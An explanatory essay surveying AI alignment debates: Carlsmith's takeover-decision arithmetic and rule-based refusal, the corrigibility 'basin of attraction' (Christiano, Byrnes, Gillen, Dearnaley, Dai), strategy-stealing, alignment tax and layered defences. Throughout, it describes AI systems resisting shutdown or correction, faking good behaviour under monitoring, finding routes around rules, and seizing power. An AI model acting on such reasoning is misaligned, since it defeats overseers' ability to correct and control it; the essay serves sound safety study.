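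He still finds the premise plausible. Some of the models' private reasoning that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo have published reads to him like the thoughts of an alien mind, with odd phrases repeated as a model considers whether to cheat. But as of November 2025, he hadn't seen a convincing case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. When models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they were mostly trying to finish a task, acting out a recognisable character, or pursuing something like helpfulness, though some may have valued survival or power for its own sake.

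The book also argues that strange drives would make an AI want to take over because, among many drives, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI can always use more resources. If an AI had 20 independent drives, each with a 10% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be about 88%. Carlsmith points out that an AI might not have many drives, and might care only about some odd version of reward. Even an AI that would like more power may not think taking it is worthwhile overall.

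### Refusing to go rogue

The earlier inequality for when an AI gains by attempting a takeover, p > N, left out scruples and the cost of failure. In his essay, Carlsmith includes both. Let f be how bad the AI considers a failed attempt, and c how strongly it objects to the actions an attempt requires. The attempt is then worthwhile when

p − (1 − p)f − c > N.

Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the AI assigns a value of N = 0.2 to a future run by humans. Without scruples or fear of failure, it would try. If f is 0.1 and c is 0.05, the left side falls to 0.18, which is less than N, so the AI refuses. Neither f nor c has to be exact, and the calculation is the same even if people would dislike the AI's favourite world.

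Carlsmith therefore wants safety to rest more on how an AI judges actions than on which distant outcomes it prefers. An honest person, in his sense, won't lie now even if refusing means they will tell five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Similarly, an AI should follow an instruction to shut down even though it can't follow any instructions afterwards.

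He argues that this kind of motivation tolerates more error. Suppose one AI is motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour in training. They will disagree about some cases, but so do honest people, and we don't conclude that one of them is a liar. The AI only has to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, which is like recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, whereas optimising the future for a set of values is like searching for the most catlike image possible.

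Carlsmith adds that even an AI that did try to be as schmonest as possible might behave oddly without being dangerous. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, but choosing the action that best fits some description usually doesn't.

So strange motivations lead to disaster only if the AI behaves strangely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, and does so by seeking power. If it behaves strangely on one dangerous input in a thousand, and seeks power in one in a hundred of those cases, it has about a 0.1% chance of seeking power at least once over a hundred dangerous inputs, and is almost certain to do so over a million. Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies of an AI go rogue, people can use the rest to deal with them. That would work if the failures were scattered, but not if the same situation made every copy go rogue.

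In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith said he knows of no argument for the fragility of safe behaviour comparable to the one for the fragility of value. Such an argument would have to show that slightly different decision rules, which produced identical behaviour in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. This is a fair challenge to anyone certain of doom. But a lack of proof that these rules are fragile doesn't show that they are robust, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does.

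### Ways around a rule

Carlsmith concedes that refusal could fail even if an AI understands its rules well. Developers want some systems to pursue difficult goals over years, such as making money for a company, and rules against breaking the law or resisting shutdown will get in the way. A capable planner may find a route that the rules don't cover. In the calculation above, if the AI finds an equally promising route that it hardly objects to (c = 0.01), the left side rises to 0.22 and the AI goes ahead. Developers can forbid that route too, but there may be others. Making the AI's motives more human wouldn't be enough, because some routes to power might not break any human moral rule.

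The strength of the rule is also hard to choose. A rule that stops an AI with a 30% chance of success is far too weak if that chance rises to 99%. But an AI with an absolute rule against lying might spend all its effort on reducing the probability that anything it says is false. Carlsmith thinks rules need a large but finite weight, which requires some precision. He also wants them to cover indirect violations, such as an AI building a second AI to lie for it.

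One reply to Carlsmith's essay doubted that developers can instil such rules deeply. The commenter argued that people follow norms largely because they care about what kind of person they are and find it rewarding to think of themselves as good, whereas developers will mostly train AI systems to get results. The commenter therefore expects the rules to become an outer layer around a planner that pursues results and treats a request to stop as an obstacle. Carlsmith agrees that goals and rules are in tension, but the two differ over how deeply training can instil a rule, and neither has a measurement that settles the question.

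He is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate capability, which could do valuable research but would still have difficulty taking over. People can restrict what these systems are able to do, so p stays low and moderate scruples are enough.

### What training still has to get right

Turner and Carlsmith each replace a very demanding requirement with one that may be easier to meet. Turner's diamond AI doesn't need a grader that is right about all 10²⁰ plans. He concedes that people may have to reward the AI very carefully in situations involving diamonds, at least until it is clever enough to guide its own training. But those situations actually occur, and there are far fewer of them than possible plans.

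Training doesn't have to be free of mistakes either, but some mistakes matter far more than others. Suppose people reward an AI 1,000 times, 990 times for real diamonds and 10 times for photographs that fool them. The idea "things that are diamonds" explains 990 of the rewards, while "things that look like diamonds to the camera" explains all 1,000. Although 99% of the rewards were correct, the full set fits the wrong value slightly better. Ten rewards given at random would do much less harm, because no simple alternative would explain them. Designers most need to avoid consistent errors, and they are unlikely to notice one that comes from their own judgement.

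Carlsmith thinks the AI first has to follow instructions in situations where it couldn't do serious harm, and people have to judge correctly whether it does. Second, people have to make sure that it isn't pretending, and that its good behaviour will continue when it does have dangerous options. Third, the instructions have to rule out going rogue. Strange drives make the second step harder, since people can't predict what an AI will do by imagining what they would do in its place. Carlsmith is very worried about pretence, and thinks strange drives are one obvious way it could arise.

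Yudkowsky and Soares expect the change from safe to dangerous situations to be enormous for a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to keep the change small. They could make a system more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before giving it any. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work. If the AI can't tell which tasks they will check, the dangerous ones look just like training to it.

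A commenter objected that extrapolating from past behaviour is the wrong way to think about very intelligent systems. An AI that cares only about reward will behave well only as long as its overseers can control it. Random checks are a good answer to this while a caught AI still has something to lose, but they don't help once it can succeed with a single unchecked action.

If developers still can't control the motives of AI systems more precisely by the time they are ready to build a superintelligence, Carlsmith wants them to look for another way of building it rather than rely on refusal. Earlier AI systems would do much of the research.

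## Systems that help to correct their own errors

Letting earlier AI systems do alignment research is much safer if those systems want people to correct them. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it and helps them to do so. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* defines corrigibility more narrowly, as "a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values". Paul Christiano uses the word more broadly in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, keep him informed, clarify his preferences, leave him in control, and make sure they continue to do all this.

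### A ravine instead of a balance beam

Suppose an AI has learned a distorted version of its overseer's preferences and now helps to design its successor. An AI that pursues its own preferences will want a successor that shares them, including the distortion, and any copying mistakes will add to it. A corrigible AI will instead want its successor to share the overseer's preferences. It knows these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better, so it has a reason to look for its own errors even though it doesn't yet know what they are.

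Christiano concludes that a good end state has a basin of attraction around it, meaning that many different starting points lead to it. He compares an AI that must preserve exactly the right goals to someone on a balance beam, who could fall off at any moment, and a corrigible AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side does no harm. If he is right, developers need an AI that is close enough to human values to be corrigible, not one that shares them exactly.

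Christiano expects that an AI that acts on what its overseer wants in the short term can fairly easily learn to help correct its own errors. Such an AI turns off when someone presses the off button because that is what the person wants, so its designers don't have to balance its incentives delicately. It doesn't need a detailed model of human psychology to predict that people dislike being lied to. Christiano also argues that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan, so an AI clever enough to deceive people should be able to tell that they would object.

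Christiano is much less relaxed about an AI that pursues its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. If its values are slightly wrong, or it infers values slightly differently from how the overseer would on reflection, the AI and the overseer become adversaries and the AI no longer has a reason to accept correction. So he agrees with the exactness view about some designs.

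Christiano says his picture is a simplification. Some small changes to a mind would push it out of the ravine, and designers have to make those changes unlikely. Learned corrigibility can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, a problem that security amplification was meant to reduce. Designers also can't rely on an AI to repair a fault in the reasoning it uses to look for faults.

### How errors shrink or grow

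A toy model with invented numbers helps to separate the points in dispute. Let eₙ be the gap between what the nth generation of an AI pursues and what its overseers want. Each generation passes on a times its own error, and mistakes in building the next one add 0.1:

eₙ₊₁ = a × eₙ + 0.1.

With a = 0.8, each generation removes a fifth of the error it inherits and adds 0.1. An error of 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.82, and eventually settles at 0.5, where the amount removed equals the amount added. With a = 1.1, an error of 1 grows to 1.2, then 1.42, and keeps growing without limit.

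| a | Error after ten generations, starting from 0 | Error after ten generations, starting from 1 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 1.59 | 4.19 | grows without limit |

An AI that faithfully preserves its slightly wrong goals has a = 1. Christiano claims that a corrigible AI has a below 1. If he is right, a good correction process matters more than a good start. After ten generations, a system that began with no error and has a = 1.1 has a larger error than one that began with an error of 1 and has a = 0.8.

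An a below 1 isn't enough if the remaining error is still too large. If any error above 0.3 leads to disaster, a system with a = 0.8 still ends in disaster despite correcting itself, because its error settles at 0.5. Developers would have to lower a to about 0.67, or reduce the new error per generation from 0.1 to 0.06. Someone can therefore believe that the basin exists and still think that alignment takes a lot of precision.

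In the model so far, a is the same for errors of every size, so there is no threshold beyond which correction fails. Suppose instead that a is 0.8 for errors below 2 but 1.1 for larger ones, perhaps because a system that is too far off stops seeking help. An error of 1.9 then shrinks towards 0.5, while an error of 2.1 grows forever, so a small difference in the initial error near 2 determines whether it shrinks or grows.

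Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, since any other goal could give it a reason to resist shutdown. In *0. CAST* (2024), he doubted Christiano's view that corrigibility would emerge automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences, but he expected an almost-corrigible AI to help people make it more corrigible. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applied the proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. According to an 80,000 Hours interview with Harms, essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested the idea in practice.

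### Drift that the AI doesn't notice

In the toy model, a stays fixed from one generation to the next, but Steve Byrnes worries that learning could change it. He would accept the basin argument if developers had a perfect meter for corrigibility and trained the AI whenever the reading fell, because training tends to improve whatever the meter measures. But a corrigible AI and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons, so he doesn't know how to build such a meter. Without one, the AI has to monitor itself. It must understand corrigibility, want it, and know itself well enough to notice when it is changing. Something it learns could weaken any or all of these.

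Byrnes imagines an AI devoted to helping its supervisor. It reads a psychology textbook and realises how much she loves her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes towards people, it begins to care about the friend too. It then decides that it wouldn't help the supervisor if she ever tried to hurt the friend, unlikely as that is. The AI is no longer fully corrigible, though it hasn't made any factual mistake. The exception is good by its new standards, so it doesn't want to change back.

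He also pointed out that an AI could drift in millions of ways and that self-correction has to work against all of them. Rohin Shah replied that one ability might deal with them all. There are far more ways to break a glass than to handle it safely, he said, but most glasses in his house are intact because people know what they are doing. Shah expected an AI's goals to become more stable as it becomes more intelligent. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will probably press one, while an adult who knows what they do can avoid them.

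Byrnes thought that an AI can't know what a new idea will do to its goals until it has had the idea. He wanted to still care about reducing suffering in ten years, but knew of no way to guarantee this except to stop learning. The important question for him was whether an AI would become smart enough to keep its goals stable before it became smart enough to be dangerous if they drifted. Making AI more capable in general brings both points closer and doesn't obviously change which comes first.

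As one remedy, Byrnes considered keeping an old copy of the AI and letting it veto changes in the new one. The old copy wouldn't drift, but it might struggle to judge a successor that understands much more. Byrnes isn't certain of failure. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says alignment is much harder than most researchers who focus on language models seem to think, but less intractable than Yudkowsky believes.

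### Testing a ship on a lake

People would also do much of the correcting, at least at first. Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that they would soon run out of errors they could see, while the most important ones would remain.

He imagines builders designing a new kind of cargo ship. They can test it only on a lake, but they must promise the customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests reveal leaks, drag and poor handling under load, which the builders fix easily. When the ship passes every test, most of the difficult work is still ahead. They have to estimate how hard ocean waves can hit, test whether each part is strong enough, and allow for salt, sea life and human error. They can succeed if they understand how the ocean differs from the lake, which they can't learn from more lake tests.

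An AI tested in a laboratory has little power, has learned little on the job and hasn't tried to improve itself. Gillen lists several flaws that might appear only later, after the AI has helped with, say, ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. The AI could have a desire that it never thinks about until the desire becomes achievable. Its good behaviour could depend on habits that it drops once it examines them. Or it might seek the approval of an imagined overseer, but consult this overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does, and so eventually stop consulting it.

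Training the AI on examples of its bad behaviour may hide the cause instead of removing it. Shah had a similar worry about penalising bad reasoning. If the cause is hidden, developers also lose their evidence of the problem.

Hidden errors can make progress look much better than it is. Suppose an initial error of 1 consists of 0.9 that tests can detect and 0.1 that they can't, and each round of testing and repair halves the detectable part. After ten rounds, the detectable error has fallen about a thousandfold, to 0.0009, but the total has fallen only about tenfold, to just over 0.1. If conditions outside the laboratory then make the hidden part 20 times larger, the total is about 2, twice the initial error.

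A corrigible AI would presumably want to report its hidden flaws. Gillen replies that it is mostly in the same position as the researchers, guessing how it will behave in conditions it hasn't met. He agrees that better tools for inspecting models would improve the odds somewhat, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly. He isn't reassured by close monitoring throughout the change either, since a very capable AI could fake good behaviour. Even its written reasoning may not give a warning, because some flaws won't show up there until the conditions that trigger them arrive.

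Gillen concludes that this way of developing AI is nearly guaranteed to fail. He sees one good outcome, in which engineers realise that they can't find and fix problems well enough, and pause to develop designs whose beliefs and desires they can read.

Gillen imagined flaws that would survive every available test and judged by feel how likely they were. "Nearly guaranteed" is a strong conclusion to draw from this method. He admits that someone using it may think of many implausible flaws and overestimate the risk, though they may also miss real ones.

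A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the AI has started to notice a problem but still wants to report it. Gillen granted that there could be, but thought most of his examples were more sudden, since someone who decides that a habit is bad usually stops endorsing it immediately. Others replied that people often keep up a habit long after deciding it is bad, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen agreed that losing religion was a decent comparison, with the developers as a pastor who might notice the doubts and intervene. Developers who check every week have several chances to catch a change that takes months, but perhaps none to catch one that takes an afternoon.

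Roger Dearnaley, who has written several essays defending the basin, objected that the ship doesn't have to go straight from the lake into a storm. Its builders can take it to sea for half an hour on a calm day and then spend a long time studying the measurements. He also expected the AI to do more of the correcting as it became more capable. But he agreed that this kind of work is slow, and he worried that developers would rush it.

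### The minimum at the start

Dearnaley thinks that an AI could reason its way from rough alignment to full alignment. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024), he lists four ideas that it needs at the beginning:

1. Fallible people made its goals, so the goals may be wrong. It can't check them by consulting the goals themselves, because any set of goals favours itself.
2. People would want its goals to match theirs as well as possible.
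3. Any mismatch is a design flaw that someone should correct.
4. When what it wants conflicts with what people want, it does what people want.

These ideas take up 231 words in the essay, and none requires detailed knowledge of human values. Dearnaley compares omitting them to building an aeroplane without wings, a much bigger mistake than leaving a fastener loose.

His follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), sets out the AI's reasoning in 23 steps and gives three conditions for the process to work. The AI must be willing to change its goals and stay willing after each change. It must care what people want as well as understand it. And the research into what people want must make progress overall without ever taking the AI outside the basin. People also have to survive until the AI's goals are right, so Dearnaley warns in capital letters against risking killing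 everyone.

He thinks the most obvious way to miss the basin is to build an AI with too much self-interest, which a model could easily pick up from human writing. A very selfish AI might follow all 23 steps of the argument, agree that its selfishness is a mistake, and keep it anyway. A slightly selfish AI would let people remove its selfishness. The edge of the basin is where the AI's self-interest exactly balances its concern for its makers and the force of the argument.

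A commenter objected that Dearnaley uses "purpose" in two senses. An AI may pursue a different purpose from the one people built it for, and it can understand the difference without caring about it. It might conclude that its makers gave it the wrong goal and think "too bad for them". This objection seems right against the idea that a good argument could bring an indifferent AI into the basin. It weakens Christiano's claim much less, because that claim is about an AI that already wants to satisfy its overseer. Being short doesn't make the four ideas easy to instil. Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is reliably getting an AI that knows it is there to do what people want and acts accordingly.

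Gillen and Dearnaley also disagreed about how long an AI should keep accepting correction. Dearnaley's AI treats a correction as evidence about what people want, so each one sways it less once it has learned a great deal. Suppose it thinks the odds are a million to one in favor of people wanting some plan, and each independent protest is ten times as likely if they don't want it. Six protests would bring the odds down to even, but if the odds started at a trillion to one, it would take twelve.

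Gillen thinks an AI that eventually stops listening isn't corrigible, because the point of corrigibility is to protect people from mistakes in the AI's design, including mistakes in how it learns their values. Dearnaley answered that a good reasoner faced with a series of very surprising protests would suspect it had overlooked something and look for a new explanation. He accepts that the AI would eventually treat people only as a source of evidence, since by then it would know what they want at least as well as they could tell it. That is safe if the AI's way of learning values is sound, but if it is slightly wrong, Christiano's warning about AI systems that infer their overseers' values applies here too.

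### Overseers can be wrong too

Even an AI that agrees perfectly with its overseers may not lead to a good future. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai points out that overseers may be mistaken about their own values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or surround themselves with advisers who agree with them. They may also be careless about new dangers, such as messages an AI designed to persuade them.

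The overseers and their AI together resemble a single agent with distorted values. Dai argues that such an agent can end up with good values only if there is a basin of attraction around what people would value if they corrected their mistakes, as well as one around corrigibility. But if human values have a broad basin, an AI that learned them directly could benefit from it too, which would weaken Christiano's case for preferring corrigibility.

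One commenter guessed that this second basin exists if people are careful enough, and that it is thick in some directions and very thin in others. Dai doubted that people would be careful. By his generous estimate, the equivalent of three full-time people were working on the relevant philosophical questions in connection with AI risk.

Another commenter thought mistaken values are an existential problem only if they become permanent, and read Christiano as trying to prevent that. Dai replied that overseers who don't want to hear criticism could make their mistakes permanent even with a corrigible AI. He thought some forms of value learning might be safer, because people could examine what the AI had learned about their attitudes and perhaps see that something was wrong.

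A third worry was that people and AI could reach a future that people today would rightly reject, through small steps that everyone approves at the time. The commenter's example was a population with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Nobody in that world would ask for a correction, so a corrigible AI would not make one.

Dai's argument assumes that people can be wrong about their own values, which some philosophers deny. It also sets a higher standard than avoiding takeover, so someone who only wants people to stay in charge could accept the whole argument and still consider a corrigible AI a success. Institutions can correct overseers too, if the overseers let them.

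### Errors a basin can't absorb

If there is a basin, developers can leave most of the details of human values for later, but they can't put off fixing an error that the AI will defend. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception would almost never matter, so the AI may look more than 99.9% corrigible. Yet it would work against any attempt to remove the exception. The share of situations in which an AI behaves well is therefore a poor measure of how close it is to being corrigible.

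Engineers couldn't repair the Mars Observer probe because its fault also cut off contact. Correcting an AI similarly depends on its willingness to accept correction, so that willingness has to survive every change that people make to the AI or that it makes to itself.

A mistake in defining corrigibility could be just as hard to undo. Harms proposed a formula that rewards an AI for giving people power. It measured how well things turn out by people's values when their actions express those values, and subtracted how well things turn out when their actions express random values. He meant the subtraction only to set a zero point, but later realised that an AI could raise its score by lowering the subtracted amount. It could do this by ruining the world, by the standards of most possible values, whenever people's actions matched their real values, as they normally do. An AI that followed the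 formula would have no incentive to let anyone correct it, so Harms abandoned the formula.

The AI therefore has to really want to be corrected, without exceptions that it would protect, and keep wanting this as it learns. It also has to avoid irreversible harm while its other errors remain, and its overseers have to stay willing to notice their own errors. All these conditions must be met by the first critical try.

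Dearnaley warns that developers can't rely on asking an AI whether it has the right attitude, since it may lie. He suggests keeping it contained and testing whether it will let them reduce its self-interest. A refusal would be a clear warning, but acceptance would be weaker evidence that it has the right attitude, since the AI may behave well only while people can still stop it.

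## Imperfect systems among rivals and institutions

If an AI behaves well only while people can stop it, its safety depends on how its power compares with everyone else's. Katja Grace emphasised this in her 2019 reply to the claim that value is fragile. She agreed that an AI with imperfect values would be a big problem if it took over the world suddenly. But AI might instead become a large part of the world's systems while people can still modify it, change how they use it and build replacements. She argued that the outcome would then depend on how strongly its errors push the world away from good futures, compared with how strongly people can push back. In the longer run, people also have to correct the errors deeply enough before AI makes most decisions.

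Grace saw this as an empirical question about the size of different effects, and she hadn't seen much analysis of it. Suppose misaligned systems make 1% of the world's important decisions, and their share doubles every year. It reaches half after about five and a half years. A law that takes three years to pass is in place when the share is 8%, which may be early enough. If the systems' values are just as wrong but their share doubles every three months, it reaches half after about 17 months, long before the law passes.

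Grace pointed out that this kind of struggle already exists. Many individuals, corporations and political processes pursue aims that don't match broad human values, while laws, social pressure and individual campaigners hold them back. These restraints aren't perfectly aligned either. She found the current situation alarming, but it wasn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would be worse than the misaligned processes we already have, and it might even strengthen the restraints.

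A commenter replied that the restraints work because even the strongest actors today are fairly weak. No government has worked out how to eliminate dissent, and no army how to stop terrorism. The commenter expected things to be very different with an actor more powerful than most others combined, even if it gained that power slowly, through steps that each seemed worthwhile. So Grace's argument depends on people keeping enough power to make corrections, even if change is gradual.

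### Errors that last and errors that hide

Wei Dai worried that the arrival of advanced AI might be the last good chance to get alignment right, including correcting people's mistakes about their own values, and that any misalignment left afterwards could be permanent. He was less worried that imperfect AI would be worse than today's corporations and politics. Grace had suggested that even a future with its errors locked in might look like a utopia to us, though not the best one possible. They could both be right, because a future worth 90% of the best one could be wonderful by today's standards and still mean permanently losing a tenth of what people could have had.

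Evan Hubinger thought Grace's argument mostly works for an AI that has learned a rough version of the intended goal, but not for a deceptive one, whose real goal may be very different. A deceptive system might also interfere with its own training, which would slow the corrections Grace relied on. And a system that wasn't deceptive when training ended could become so later, perhaps because a competing AI chose outputs that would make it deceptive. We therefore can't estimate the speed of correction without knowing what kind of error the AI has.

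### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason to think that people could keep most of their influence even if some powerful AI systems were never aligned. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

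Christiano's version assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, argued that the humans can divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry the humans should expect to end up with 99% of the total. The argument requires only that an equally good strategy exists, so the humans don't need to copy the AI's moves as it makes them. Christiano expects a large majority to do better in practice, because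 it can stop a minority from doing something bad.

This sets a much lower standard for alignment than requiring an AI to have exactly the right values. An AI that works for people has to gather and protect resources about as well as an unaligned AI would, and leave people in control of them. It doesn't have to know what the best future looks like. Christiano says this lower standard is an important reason he thinks people can solve alignment.

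*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* adds that humanity would have to make two kinds of mistake to lose all its power. It would have to hand some power to a system that won't give it back, and then let that system outgrow everyone else. If people accidentally give 10% of their influence to an AI that spends it all on making paperclips, they lose only that 10%. They are in much greater danger if the AI uses its share to gain more power.

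Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is a failure of alignment. If people can build very capable AI systems but can't direct them, building one is a good strategy only for someone who likes the goals it happens to have.

Several other failures come from what people care about. People need to stay alive, so an AI could threaten them with an engineered plague, though machines also rely on complicated infrastructure that people could attack. Holders of 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half, and people who want it to survive can't credibly make the same threat. People also spend most of their resources on things other than the distant future. If they invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's 1% competes with 9.9%, and the AI could end up with about 9% of the influence.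 Christiano expected most of these problems to be less serious than alignment, but he had no strong view about threats.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes two more practical obstacles. People may not understand a rival's strategy, particularly if the rival hides it, or they may understand it but be unable to carry it out. For example, a person can know that the Go program AlphaGo searches huge numbers of positions but be unable to do the same.

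Dai thought these obstacles would be worse for a corrigible AI, because an AI that respects its users' short-term wishes will also respect their mistakes, and people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that he meant wishes more like making money while ensuring that the user stays in control of it, rather than "start a car company", which leaves the AI free to choose subtle methods. But he acknowledged that users may not be able to tell whether they are in control, so the AI has to work out what they would count as control if they understood the situation. His standard therefore still requires some precision, because the AI must not be badly wrong about what leaves users in charge, even if it knows very little about their ideal future.

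Rohin Shah asked how people would come to hold 99% of the resources in the first place. He was most worried about scenarios in which people failed to solve alignment but deployed AI anyway, and he expected unaligned systems to get most of the resources there.

### The cost of growing more slowly

Even with a 99% share, aligned actors could lose their lead if alignment slows their growth. They may have to spend time testing their systems, obey laws that rivals ignore, and turn down profitable but harmful opportunities. Researchers call these disadvantages an alignment tax.

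Suppose that aligned actors start with 99% of the world's resources and grow at a yearly rate g, while unaligned rivals start with 1% and grow at a faster rate r. The rivals draw level after

t = ln 99 / ln((1 + r) / (1 + g)) years.

If aligned actors grow 10% a year and their rivals 12%, this takes about 255 years. At rates of 100% and 150%, it takes about 21 years. The table also covers other starting shares.

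| Yearly growth, aligned against rivals | Aligned actors start with 90% | Start with 99% | Start with 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% against 12% | 122 years | 255 years | 383 years |
| 100% against 120% | 23 years | 48 years | 72 years |
| 100% against 150% | 10 years | 21 years | 31 years |

In both of the first two rows, aligned actors grow a sixth more slowly than their rivals. But when everyone grows faster, this disadvantage takes effect in less than a fifth of the time. So a disadvantage that hardly matters in today's economy could be serious in one that AI has made much faster. A larger lead helps less than one might expect, since cutting the rivals' initial share from 1% to 0.1% in the last row adds only ten years.

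The calculation assumes that the majority never uses its power against its rivals. In the case that takes 21 years, the rivals still have less than 9% of the resources after ten years. If the majority took a fifth of the rivals' resources at the end of each year, the two sides would grow equally fast, because 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. Christiano similarly suggests that a majority could tax away the advantage that others gain by saving more. Slower growth is therefore most dangerous if the majority can't see what its rivals own, can't agree to act, or can't enforce its decisions.

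### Values that are bad at competing

Carlsmith argues in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) that good values could still lose even if aligning AI took no extra resources. Part of the alignment tax comes from the difficulty of directing an AI towards something hard to measure, while a competitor can direct one towards something easy to measure, such as clicks. Better technical methods could remove that part. But good values may also rule out the most effective strategies, for example because they involve lying or causing a lot of suffering. An AI that perfectly shared those values would have to reject such strategies.

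Carlsmith expects AI systems to outcompete humans at almost all kinds of work, but he thinks human values could still survive. Those systems could gather resources for people, who would then decide how to use them.

He also separates two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides want an agreement that would let them have fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else, though they may struggle to make one that each can trust. Even a paperclip maximiser has a reason to agree, since it would rather turn resources into paperclips than waste them on a fight.

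An agreement won't help against agents that want the wasteful outcome for its own sake. Carlsmith's example is a "locust", an agent that only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning an entire galaxy would let it reach the next one 1% faster, a locust would burn it and move on, while a paperclip maximiser would refuse because it wants to use the galaxy. An agent with good values can't copy the locust's strategy without giving up what it was competing for.

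He tentatively concludes that the best futures would require people to stop such agents from arising or becoming too powerful. This might mean limiting what kinds of minds people can create or how fast they can expand into space. He finds this frightening too, because the power to enforce such limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation, and he isn't sure the limits would work.

How much damage locusts could do depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack. One commenter thought there was roughly an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, since attackers have to send forces over enormous distances while defenders are already there. On that view, tolerating locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith had already expressed surprise in the talk at how confident people are about space warfare. The commenter also saw around a 40% chance that some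 agent could trigger vacuum decay, a physical chain reaction that would destroy everything it reached and that territorial defences would do little to stop.

Carlsmith admits that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick any opponent from all possible value systems. There may be a possible opponent that would beat good values, even if nobody ever creates it. But he also thinks that competition could gradually push existing agents toward valuing power for its own sake, because agents that do may tend to gain more of it.

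As in the Go experiments, competitive strength may not fall on a single scale. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Institutions therefore have some influence over who wins, since their rules partly determine which strategies succeed.

### Layers of defence and gradual deployment

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more optimistic about a world with many powerful AI systems. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which he deliberately wrote without hedges, he argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He agrees that people would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy them, but he thinks the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is North Korea, a poor and isolated state today that might well rule the world if it could take its present weapons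 back 200 years.

Barak imagines measuring intelligence roughly by the computing power behind it. Some of that computing power will go to attackers, some to defenders, and the rest to ordinary business. AI makes both attackers and defenders more effective, so he expects the present order to hold as long as defenders have a large enough advantage. He acknowledges that the advantage they need could change.

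He wants many layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up, and doesn't expect one brilliant idea to make AI safe. One layer is detection, which he considers more important than refusal. If a chatbot wrongly answers 5% of dangerous questions, someone who asks 100 times has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one answer. But a monitor that notices only 5% of dangerous questions has the same chance of noticing someone who needs to ask 100 of them. Both figures assume that each question is an independent trial, and the monitor only helps if somebody investigates its warnings before the harm is done.

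Barak expects AI to improve unevenly and spread gradually, so that people may recognise the arrival of AGI only in retrospect. Gradual spread lets developers learn from real use, but it also means that by the time an AI scientist that might solve alignment exists, other systems with the potential for great harm will already be doing important work. He therefore wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety all along, instead of waiting for such a scientist.

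Institutions can be very slow to adopt a known fix. Researchers knew about weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying computer files, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020. Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but Barak says it took 50 years to cut deaths per distance flown about a hundredfold, and he doesn't think AI developers have that long. A hundredfold cut over 50 years is a fall of roughly 9% a year. If AI failures per use fell at the same rate while use doubled every year, the total number of failures would still rise by about 80% a year. In Grace's terms, misaligned influence would be growing much faster than correction.

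For high-stakes uses, he still wants developers to be able to make an AI follow its specification as reliably as the job requires, even when an adversary supplies part of its input. He says nobody knows how to do this yet. So someone can believe that the world as a whole will survive many failures and also demand great precision from the systems that could do the most damage.

### When being stronger isn't enough

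A strong defence still lets a few attacks through, and how much that matters depends on how much damage each one does. Suppose defenders face 1,000 attacks, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success. On average, one succeeds. If each successful attack destroys a thousandth of what people value, they lose about 0.1% on average. If any successful attack destroys everything, they have a 63% chance of losing everything. Being much stronger than the attackers is therefore enough only when each successful attack does limited damage.

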